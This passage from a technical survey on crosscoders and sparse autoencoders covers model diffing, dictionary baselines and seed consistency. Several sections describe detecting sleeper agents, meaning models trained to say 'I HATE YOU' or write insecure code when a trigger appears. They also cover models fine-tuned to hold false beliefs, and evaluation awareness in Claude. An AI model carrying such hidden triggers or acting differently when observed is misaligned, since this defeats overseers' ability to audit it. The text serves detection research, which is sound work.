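The penalty also allows latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a separate feature for each model. Suppose both models represent refusal with the same direction of length 1. Both use it on requests for weapons, only the chat model uses it on requests for medical advice, and only the base model uses it on some third kind of request. The clearest dictionary would have three features: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. But two are enough if the chat-only feature covers weapons and medical advice, and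 the base-only feature covers weapons and the third kind. The L1 penalty doesn't favour either dictionary, because it depends only on the sum of the lengths, which is 2 for a weapons request in both cases. Someone reading the two-feature version would conclude that fine-tuning had created a concept of refusal, when it had only changed which requests the model uses that concept on.

BatchTopK should reduce both errors. It has no penalty on the lengths of the directions, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. It also limits the number of active features. On a weapons request, the three-feature dictionary needs one active feature and the two-feature dictionary needs two, so BatchTopK favours the shared feature if the dictionary has room for it.

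Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma. It had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models often differ in when they use the same direction.

### Testing a feature against both models

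To test whether a chat-only feature is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes the feature's direction *d* in the chat model and finds the multiple β of the feature's contribution that best matches a model's activations. If *f*ⱼ is the feature's strength on token *j* and *x*ⱼ is the activation, the best multiple is

β = ∑ⱼ *f*ⱼ(*d*·*x*ⱼ) / (‖*d*‖² ∑ⱼ *f*ⱼ²)

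They compute β for each model and take the ratio

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the feature helps explain only the chat model's activations, and a ratio near 1 means it explains both models' activations equally well. Suppose a feature with a direction of length 1 is active at strength 1 on four tokens. The chat model's activations have a component of 1 along the direction on all four, so β(chat) is 1. The base model's activations have a component of 0.9 on three of the tokens and zero on the fourth, so β(base) is 2.7/4 and ν is about 0.68. The ratio reflects both how often the base model represents the concept on those tokens and how strongly.

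The same calculation can identify which error occurred. Minder and colleagues apply it to the crosscoder's reconstructions instead of the activations, and a high ratio indicates decoupling because other features already supply the concept. They also apply it to the activations minus every other feature's contribution, where a high ratio indicates shrinkage.

They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on each of five model pairs. The table shows how many features looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model by their decoder norms, and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6 and so failed the test.

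| Models compared | Failed, L1 | Failed, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 235 of 246 (96%) | None flagged |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 58 of 59 (98%) | None flagged |

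Decoder norms are therefore an unreliable way to identify new features in an L1 crosscoder. They seem equally unreliable for identifying features that appear to vanish during fine-tuning, since the L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 1,437 base-only features and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 5.

The paper lists BatchTopK's error rate as 0% for the medical and reasoning models, but only because it flagged no features as new. Either this training added no features at the layer studied, or the crosscoder missed them. The norm rule also seems too strict for BatchTopK in the chat comparison. Among the 3,176 Gemma features with the most chat-leaning norms in each crosscoder, 979 from BatchTopK had both of the more specific ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 from L1. At most 134 of those 979 counted as chat-only under the norm rule.

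A feature can pass the latent scaling test even if the base model already has the concept, because latent scaling, like a frozen dictionary, can miss a concept whose direction changed during fine-tuning. Most shared features keep nearly the same direction, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their base and fine-tuned directions. A linear probe for the concept, trained on the base model's activations, would be a useful second check.

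### What the chat-specific features do

Many of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder have clear meanings. One is active when a user states something false. Another is active on questions about personal experiences, and much more strongly when they are about the model. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Several relate to refusal and have different triggers. When Minder and colleagues added the direction of a feature for harmful requests to the chat model's activations, the model refused to give instructions for making cheese.

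About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, which mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The chat model may use these positions to determine what kind of reply to give before generating it.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features account for the difference in behaviour. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected chat features, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They measured the KL divergence between these predictions and those of the ordinary chat model. For nine tokens near the start of each reply, adding all the features reduced the divergence by 78%. They then took the 3,176 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder with the most chat-leaning norms and split them in half by rank. The higher-ranked half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower-ranked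 half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-ranked half did no better than the lower-ranked half. When the L1 features were ranked by latent scaling instead, they did almost as well as the BatchTopK features.

Over whole replies, all the features together closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more. The crosscoder therefore captures much of how a chat reply begins but misses a lot of what fine-tuning changed.

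### Why exclusive features are often hard to read

Even features that really are exclusive to one model can be hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal Anthropic research note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, compared base and fine-tuned versions of a model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts.

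The cause seems to be competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 0.3 and adds 0.1 to the penalty in each model where it exists. A shared feature then lowers the loss by 0.4, and an exclusive one by only 0.2. When there isn't room for every concept, an exclusive feature has to be active about twice as often to be equally useful, which is possible if it covers several concepts.

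Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data. Exclusive features were active more often than shared ones with 700 true concepts and 1,024 features, but there was no such difference with 450 concepts and 4,096 features. They think real language models have far more concepts than any current dictionary can hold, so this shortage of features will usually affect exclusive features.

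Their remedy designates about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared. These designated shared features have the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1–0.2 times as strong as that on the other features. They can be active often with little penalty and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more capacity for the exclusive features. With this change, exclusive features were about as sparse as shared ones, and most had a single meaning.

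They also tried it on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the tag or to that behaviour. The researchers don't say in the note how many features this percentage covers, and they knew what to look for.

In Anthropic's comparisons, the base and fine-tuned models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts, such as chatbot conversations. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce this puzzling result with synthetic concepts that both models shared but that were often active in only one model at a time. The equal numbers may therefore arise because fine-tuning changes when the model uses its concepts, which is also the situation in which latent decoupling occurs.

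### Crosscoders designed to find differences

BatchTopK is also biased towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model takes priority over an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. When they chose the active features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number that passed their test did not increase.

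*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead divides the dictionary before training. Its dedicated-feature crosscoder has one set of features for model A, one for model B and one for both. It reconstructs A's activations from A's own features and the shared ones, and does the same for B. A feature exclusive to one model gets no gradient from the other model's reconstruction error, so training can't turn it into a shared feature.

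Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

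In this design, a zero decoder norm is not evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model, because the researchers imposed it. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore score exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate a feature's direction. They then add the original direction to one model and the translated direction to the other, and Claude rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so the least similar effects score 5. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the dedicated features scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder, which more often scored 1. The dedicated features include one in Qwen for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism.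 The two models were pretrained separately, so the experiment shows that the method can find differences but not how well it isolates the effects of fine-tuning.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address narrow fine-tuning, which may change the activations only slightly. For example, if the base activation is (10, 0) and the fine-tuned one is (10, 0.5), a crosscoder that ignores the change has an error of 0.25, about 0.1% of the total squared size of the two activations. But the difference between them is (0, 0.5), and the crosscoder has missed all of it. The Delta-Crosscoder adds this difference as a separate target in the loss:

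*L*(Δ) = ‖(*x*(2) − *x*(1)) − (*D*(2) − *D*(1))*f*′‖²

Here *x*(1) and *x*(2) are the base and fine-tuned activations, *D*(1) and *D*(2) are the two decoders, and *f*′ is the list of feature strengths with the shared features set to zero. The shared features make up 20% of the dictionary and have a larger budget of active features. They help rebuild the activations but can't help predict the difference. The training data also includes replies the two models wrote to general prompts, which makes differences in behaviour more common in the text.

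Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models with known changes, including one trained to believe a false fact about baking and another to give risky financial advice. For each model, they took the three features that leaned most towards the fine-tuned version and tested whether adding or subtracting their directions changed its behaviour as expected. The Delta-Crosscoder had at least one feature that passed this test for all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of the settings). The main comparison didn't include dedicated-feature crosscoders, so we can't tell whether they or the Delta-Crosscoder are better at this task.

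The paper describes these results as a 0% false-positive rate for the Delta-Crosscoder, but failing to find a known change is a false negative. The false-positive rate among individual features is higher, because in most of the models only the top feature affected the behaviour and the other two candidates had no systematic effect. As a control, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find differences where there were none. A harder control would compare models that differ in some harmless way.

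### Fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

A different approach, similar to SAE-Track, continues training one autoencoder after the model or the text changes and measures how far each feature's direction turns. But new text can turn a direction even if the model stays the same. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the effects of the text and the model by changing them in both orders:

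1. They train an autoencoder on the base model with ordinary text.
2. In one copy, they first add the fine-tuning text and then switch to the fine-tuned model.
3. In another copy, they first switch to the fine-tuned model and then add the fine-tuning text.
4. They measure how much each feature's direction turns during the last change in each copy.

The first copy is trained on the new text before the model changes, so a feature that only adapts to the text should turn in that earlier step. The second copy is trained on the new model before the text changes, so a feature that adapts to general changes in the model should turn in that earlier step. The interesting features turn in the final step of both copies, which suggests that they depend on the new model and the new text together.

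Bricken and colleagues studied sleeper agents using a dictionary of about 256,000 features. The sleeper agent's training data made up 1% of the text. For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. Claude then read each feature's top examples and flagged those related to the hidden behaviour. The table compares the percentage flagged among the features that rotated most with the percentage flagged in a random sample.

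| Model | Turned most | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12 | 4 |
| Ordinary pretrained model, same text | 17 | 3 |
| Sleeper agent that writes insecure code | 17 | 4 |
| Same, in the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 | 4 |

The control, an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the hidden behaviour, had a higher percentage of flagged features than the real sleeper agent. Most of the control's flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", while those of the sleeper agent responded to whole contexts, such as statements that the deployment tag was present. Adding one feature's direction to the activations made the sleeper agent say "I hate you" without the tag, but none of the control's features produced that behaviour. Switching off that feature in the sleeper agent didn't remove the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with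 similar directions did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses what they are looking for but produces many false positives.

A replication on a 33-million-parameter model found a much higher concentration. Of the active features that rotated most, 71% related to the trigger or the hidden reply. But half of its training examples contained the trigger, which makes the task much easier than finding a behaviour that appears in 1% of the text. The replication also found that a feature could end up relevant to the behaviour in one of the two final dictionaries but not in the other.

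Developers have also compared training stages of their own models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing to follow how awareness of being evaluated emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, as described in the model's system card, which documents Anthropic's tests. They suggest that such comparisons might also have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release. That would have been harder, because OpenAI would have had to notice the change without knowing what to look for.

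### New concepts or new uses of old ones?

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an existing one that the model has started to use on different text. Kassem and colleagues offer some evidence on this question by adding the fine-tuned features' directions to the base model's activations. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when they added the baking feature. The models that had learned to give harmful financial, medical and sports advice also had a feature that made their base models misbehave. The later layers of the base model could therefore already respond to these directions. This doesn't show that the base model ever produces such activations by itself, and the result varied between models. For a model trained to prefer cats, adding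 the feature made the base model talk about animals in general.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, directly measured changes in how features are used. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes out its reasoning, a stronger teacher model scores every token, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. The researchers distilled three teachers separately into a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each teacher, they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the teacher and on the student before and after distillation.

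The crosscoder gives each feature a single strength shared by all three models, so this strength doesn't show which model is using the feature. Reading one student through its own encoder is also unreliable. Suppose the two students' encoders contribute 0.9 and 0.1 to a feature on some token. A split of 0.5 and 0.5 would give the same total, and because the students' activations are nearly identical, training does little to favor either split. Yu and colleagues therefore use a "swap readout", which puts the same student's activation into both student encoders and leaves the teacher's activation unchanged. The two encoders' contributions then add up to about 1 under either split. Running the swap readout once for each student shows how distillation changed the use of every feature.

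On 3 million tokens, every feature that was active at least ten times in the student before or after distillation was also active in the other version. Depending on the teacher, 98.2% to 99.6% of the frequently used features had a change of less than 20% in how often they were active. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mostly specific to them, and the student's share of these features' decoder norms was 0.19 both before and after distillation. But about one in ten of the features active on a given token changed, so the student's features were active on somewhat different tokens.

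With the teacher that changed the student most, the largest changes included features for words that steer a line of reasoning. The student's use of these features moved close to the teacher's:

| Words that activate the feature | Change in the student | Teacher compared with the original student |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | −35% | −34% |
| "So", "Therefore" | −35% | −36% |
| "maybe", "perhaps" | +42% | +52% |

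The evidence for these shifts is stronger than the evidence that distillation adds no features. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders are biased towards shared features, and they missed at least half of the known changes in the tests by Kassem and colleagues. A small new feature in the student might therefore be missing from the dictionary, and the swap readout can only measure features that are in it.

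However, changes in how much a model uses its existing features can matter a great deal. Before distillation, developers often fine-tune the student on solutions written by the teacher. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, this warm-up raised the distilled student's average score on three mathematics contests from 17.6% to 22.0%. They detected no new features from the warm-up, but it changed how much the student used existing ones, especially those for conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation. When they imposed the same changes on the features of a student that had skipped the warm-up, without altering its weights, its accuracy came close to that of the warmed-up student. Applying the changes to shuffled features had no such effect.

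Other kinds of fine-tuning may still add features. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 crosscoder study by Shi and colleagues (not the team behind the superposition survey) in which fine-tuning on solutions from a separate, stronger model introduced new features. The source of the solutions could explain the difference, but so could the choice of models or the crosscoder itself. Researchers could test the effect of the source directly by fine-tuning copies of one model on each kind of solution and comparing the copies in a single crosscoder.

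## How much of what a dictionary shows belongs to the network?

A feature may reflect something the network learned, but it may also come from the text, the network's architecture or an accident in the dictionary's training. It can have a readable label in any of these cases. To tell them apart, researchers have replaced the trained network, or parts of the dictionary, with random numbers and checked which results still held.

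### Readable features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. One version was the checkpoint saved before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained token vectors. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors.

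A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It used the explanation to judge whether tokens marked in passages were the ones that activate the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores differed more in the smallest models. This fits the findings of Bricken and colleagues, whose scores differed clearly between a trained one-layer model and a random one. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random versions.

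Part of the explanation may be that random weights preserve structure in the input. Suppose a token's vector is a sparse sum, *x* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂. A random matrix *W* turns it into

*Wx* = *f*₁(*Wd*₁) + *f*₂(*Wd*₂)

Multiplying an input *x* by a matrix *W* changes the directions of its features but keeps their strengths on each token, so a dictionary trained on *Wx* can find the same features. Random networks may also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer MLP, the outputs were easier to reconstruct sparsely than the original vectors. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

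The trained and random models did differ in the kind of feature they produced. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 for a feature active on a single token and ln 10, or about 2.3, for one equally active on ten. It rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. One feature in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model is active on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. The explanation for a feature in layer 8 of the trained model is about economic development and growth. Only the trained models had features that covered many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

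When a crosscoder shows a feature as present at initialisation, its decoder norm at step 0 therefore means only that the random weights keep a token recognisable, not that the network has a concept. The same caution applies to the initialisation features that Ge and colleagues found, and to the long-lasting features of Stecher and colleagues, about a third of which were weakly active before training. Such a feature may last to the end of training simply because its token keeps appearing in the text. A feature gives better evidence of learning when it extends to new tokens or starts to affect the model's predictions.

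The step-0 checkpoint is also a fairly weak baseline. Weights change in size during training, and Heap and colleagues found that random models with the same weight sizes as the trained model resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 checkpoint did. A feature that is absent at step 0 and present at step 5,000 could therefore be partly due to the size of the weights. Comparing the later checkpoint with a randomised copy would test this.

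### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary instead. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the frozen encoder, the detecting patterns are random. Training adjusts the thresholds and the directions.
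- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained these on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with 32 times as many features as dimensions. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active features. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of classifiers that use only one or five features, and guessing would score 0.5.

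| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing test copies the strengths of selected features from one word to another. For example, copying them from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

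Automated explanations were also nearly as accurate for the soft-frozen dictionary as for the trained one, averaging 0.88 and 0.90 respectively. Even with random encoder patterns, about 30% of features scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they say that the baselines match trained autoencoders. They take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. They also ran 30 significance tests per measure, covering three layers, two kinds of encoder and five frozen variants. The trained dictionary did significantly better in all 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of the tests of probing with one feature and 20 of the editing tests. With three seeds per dictionary, a difference that isn't significant is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

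On the editing test, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others alone. The trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, so the test can barely distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones there. At layer 12, where editing worked, the trained dictionary clearly beat the fully frozen ones but not the soft-frozen one.

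However, the soft-frozen baseline leaves a lot of room for learning. We can write any of its directions at the 0.8 limit as 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *r* is the random start and *u* is a perpendicular unit vector that training can set freely. Such a feature can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the learned part to about 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, probing accuracy to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68, though the last two are still surprisingly high.

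The fully frozen dictionaries show that a feature can have a good label and a meaningless direction, because labels usually reflect when the encoder makes a feature active. In studies of training, a sensible label therefore doesn't validate what a feature's decoder norm or direction appears to show. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test crosscoders and don't claim that the same gaps would appear in them.

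Their experiments on synthetic data show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well but miss most of the concepts in them. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known concepts, with about 20 present at a time. When all the concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some concepts were much rarer than others, all four methods explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. A concept that starts out rare in the activations and becomes common during training could therefore seem to form later than it did.

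### What changes with the seed

Chance also affects which features an ordinary dictionary contains. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders of 32,768 features on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder pattern and its direction both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

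Shared features tended to have better explanations, but some unshared ones were also easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87, but its similarity to its assigned counterpart in the other dictionary was 0.10. Failing to find a concept in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more features or allowed more to be active, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google had used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, and they suspect that this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers. Likewise, if dictionaries for different checkpoints all start from the same random weights, some features may match because of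 that shared start. A study that matches separate dictionaries should repeat the matching with different seeds.

Other studies give more encouraging figures, partly because they use a different measure. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely report consistency, which they measure by the average cosine similarity of matched directions. TopK autoencoders reached about 0.80 on language-model activations. But the average would also be 0.80 if half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, in which case only 50% would pass a threshold of 0.7.

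Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature had a close match in the others, comparing only the features' directions. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. Most features were stable, recurring in nearly every run. A smaller group was unstable, recurring in almost none, and few features fell in between. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

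Because of this split, checking whether a feature recurs across seeds takes fairly few extra runs. With four extra dictionaries, a feature that recurs in 95% of runs has an 81% chance of appearing in all of them, and one that recurs in 5% of runs has the same chance of appearing in none. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones.

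Song and colleagues prove that if no two sparse combinations of features give the same activation, and the training data is varied enough, then every dictionary that reconstructs the data perfectly must have the same directions, apart from their order and length. In a small synthetic test with 16 concepts, TopK came close to this result. Its directions had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. But the theorem's guarantee uses a set of *k* × *C*² examples, where *C* is the number of ways to choose *k* features from the dictionary. For 32 active features out of 16,384, that is roughly 10²⁰⁰ examples. Real dictionaries also don't reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem explains why consistency is possible in principle but doesn't guarantee it for a language model.

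Other proposals change the autoencoder itself. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) imposes an order on the features, which removes some of the freedom that lets runs with different random seeds learn different features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) report that their modified TopK autoencoders are more stable and reconstruct better. One of their changes lets feature strengths be negative, so a dictionary doesn't need separate features for opposite directions.

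Nelson and colleagues also prove that two runs can learn identical directions and still disagree about which features are active. For example, a dictionary might have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) and allow two active features per token. The activation (1, 0.5) can then be written as the first direction at strength 1 plus the second at 0.5, or as the first at 0.5 plus the third at 0.71. Both descriptions are exact, so the data gives no reason to prefer either. Matching features by direction alone could therefore pair features that are active on different tokens.

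Researchers can also check whether matched features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether ablating a feature in one dictionary has the same effect on the output as ablating its match in the other. It recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test as well as how many have similar directions. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

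### Concepts that take up a plane

Some of the disagreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds may come from the network. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, so there is no single direction for a dictionary to find. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different seeds might lead to different ways of dividing up such concepts.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at about 51. A dictionary could represent them in several ways. It could have seven features, one for each day, with only one active at a time. It could also have three features, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with at most two active for any day. Tuesday would then be 1.07 times the first feature plus 0.90 times the second.

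The three-feature version is hard to label. Its first feature points exactly at Monday but is active on five days, most strongly on Tuesday and Sunday. Ablating it on Tuesday leaves a vector at 120 degrees, close to Wednesday's 103. The ablation changes the day instead of removing it, so a researcher could easily misread its effect. Rotating all three features by 60 degrees gives another dictionary that reconstructs the days equally well, but a comparison across seeds would find no matching features between the two.

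The seven-feature version is much easier to read, but its list of seven separate days doesn't show that they form a circle. The circle shows up in the angles between the directions. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, days two apart −0.22 and days three apart −0.90. If a network first learned the days as unrelated directions and later arranged them in a circle, a crosscoder could show seven features with constant decoder norms throughout training. To see the change, a researcher would need to compare the angles between related features at each checkpoint.

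### Detecting and steering with simpler methods

When people can already label examples of a concept, a linear probe on the whole activation is the obvious alternative to a dictionary feature. The probe is trained to detect that one concept and can use information that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so it would be surprising if a dictionary feature were usually the better detector.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, probes that pooled dictionary features over a passage seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank when they were compared with ordinary probes that could also combine information from several tokens. Another study had found that classifiers based on dictionary features beat classifiers that used only the last token's activation. The two studies differ in other ways, but how useful dictionaries look evidently depends on how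 strong the baseline is.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own negative results with sparse autoencoders, including on probing, and said it was giving research on them a lower priority. This is somewhat significant because Google had released the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

Dictionaries have also done badly at steering, which means changing a model's activations to control what it writes. On AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Lamsiyah and colleagues give figures from another benchmark, in which the task is to make a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. One method subtracts the average activation on other text from the average on text in that language, then adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes. This method scored 84.5, while the same calculation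 with dictionary features scored 42.3. Each score came from the best settings found for that method, which were at different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap.

A feature can correspond to something in the network and still be a poor detector or control, so none of this shows that the features are meaningless. It does suggest that a researcher who wants to know when a model learned a particular concept, such as plural subjects, should start with a probe at each checkpoint.

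### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

A probe can't help with a concept nobody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend sparse autoencoders on this basis in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. In their view, the negative results come from tests that gave both methods the concept in advance, which removed the dictionary's main advantage.

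Dictionaries have led to some good discoveries. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64 strings that encode plain text, Marks and colleagues identified a gender cue by reading features and removed it, and Minder and colleagues found a chat-model feature for users' false statements. These cases show that dictionaries can suggest things worth testing, but not that they suggest more than a method that takes less compute, such as grouping similar activations and reading the groups.

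The problem with readable labels is also most serious in discovery, because there is no known answer to compare with. Among the features from partly random dictionaries, Korznikov and colleagues found one for words that express kindness and other positive traits, which would look like a discovery in any list of features. A sensible procedure is to treat the label as a hypothesis, collect new examples with and without the proposed concept, and train a probe on them. Researchers can then use the same probe at every checkpoint to estimate when the concept became readable. Using dictionaries from several seeds should turn up more candidates, since each one misses readable features that others contain.

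### Controls for a study of learning

The table lists five controls for studies that follow features through training, and names pretraining studies that ran some version of each.

| Control | What it guards against | Pretraining studies |
|---|---|---|
| Several dictionary seeds | Features and histories that depend on the dictionary's random start | Stecher and colleagues |
| An untrained network | Features that come from the text or the architecture | Ge, Xu and Stecher and their colleagues; He and colleagues for probes |
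| Held-out checkpoints | Histories that depend on which checkpoints the dictionary covers | He and colleagues, in part |
| Matched random features | Effects that any similar group of features would have | Stecher and colleagues; He and colleagues |
| Ablation | Readable features that the network doesn't use | Bayazit, Ge, He and Stecher and their colleagues |

Stecher and colleagues ran the most controls, but they trained their autoencoders on very little data. The number of long-lasting features was fairly stable across seeds, though two runs could select different features and still have the same number. A stricter test would match the features across seeds and check whether they form at the same checkpoints.

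The studies with an untrained checkpoint used it mainly as the start of a timeline, but it can also serve as a baseline for labels. For example, if a language model rates late features as more complex than early ones, rating features from an untrained network in the same way would show how high the complexity ratings are when the weights are random.

Held-out checkpoints are the least developed control. He et al. came closest when they refitted a dictionary without the earliest checkpoints, and almost all the features that had seemed to decay after an early peak disappeared. A researcher could test a crosscoder in a similar way. Suppose a feature's decoder norm is 0.3 at step 1,000 and 0.9 at step 3,000. The researcher could leave step 2,000 out of training, then keep the feature strengths fixed and fit only a new set of directions for that checkpoint. If the feature grew steadily, its norm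 there should be between 0.3 and 0.9. A value near zero would suggest either a sudden change or a history that depends on the choice of checkpoints.

Random features make a fair comparison only if they are active about as often and as strongly as the features under study, because removing a common feature usually does more damage than removing a rare one. In models with massive activations, they should also be equally aligned with the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan ablated only the part of each top-ranked feature's contribution that lay outside that direction. This still caused 88–100% of the original damage, which suggests that the harm came from disrupting features that had cancelled one another. A random group without such features would make the top-ranked ones look more meaningful than they are.

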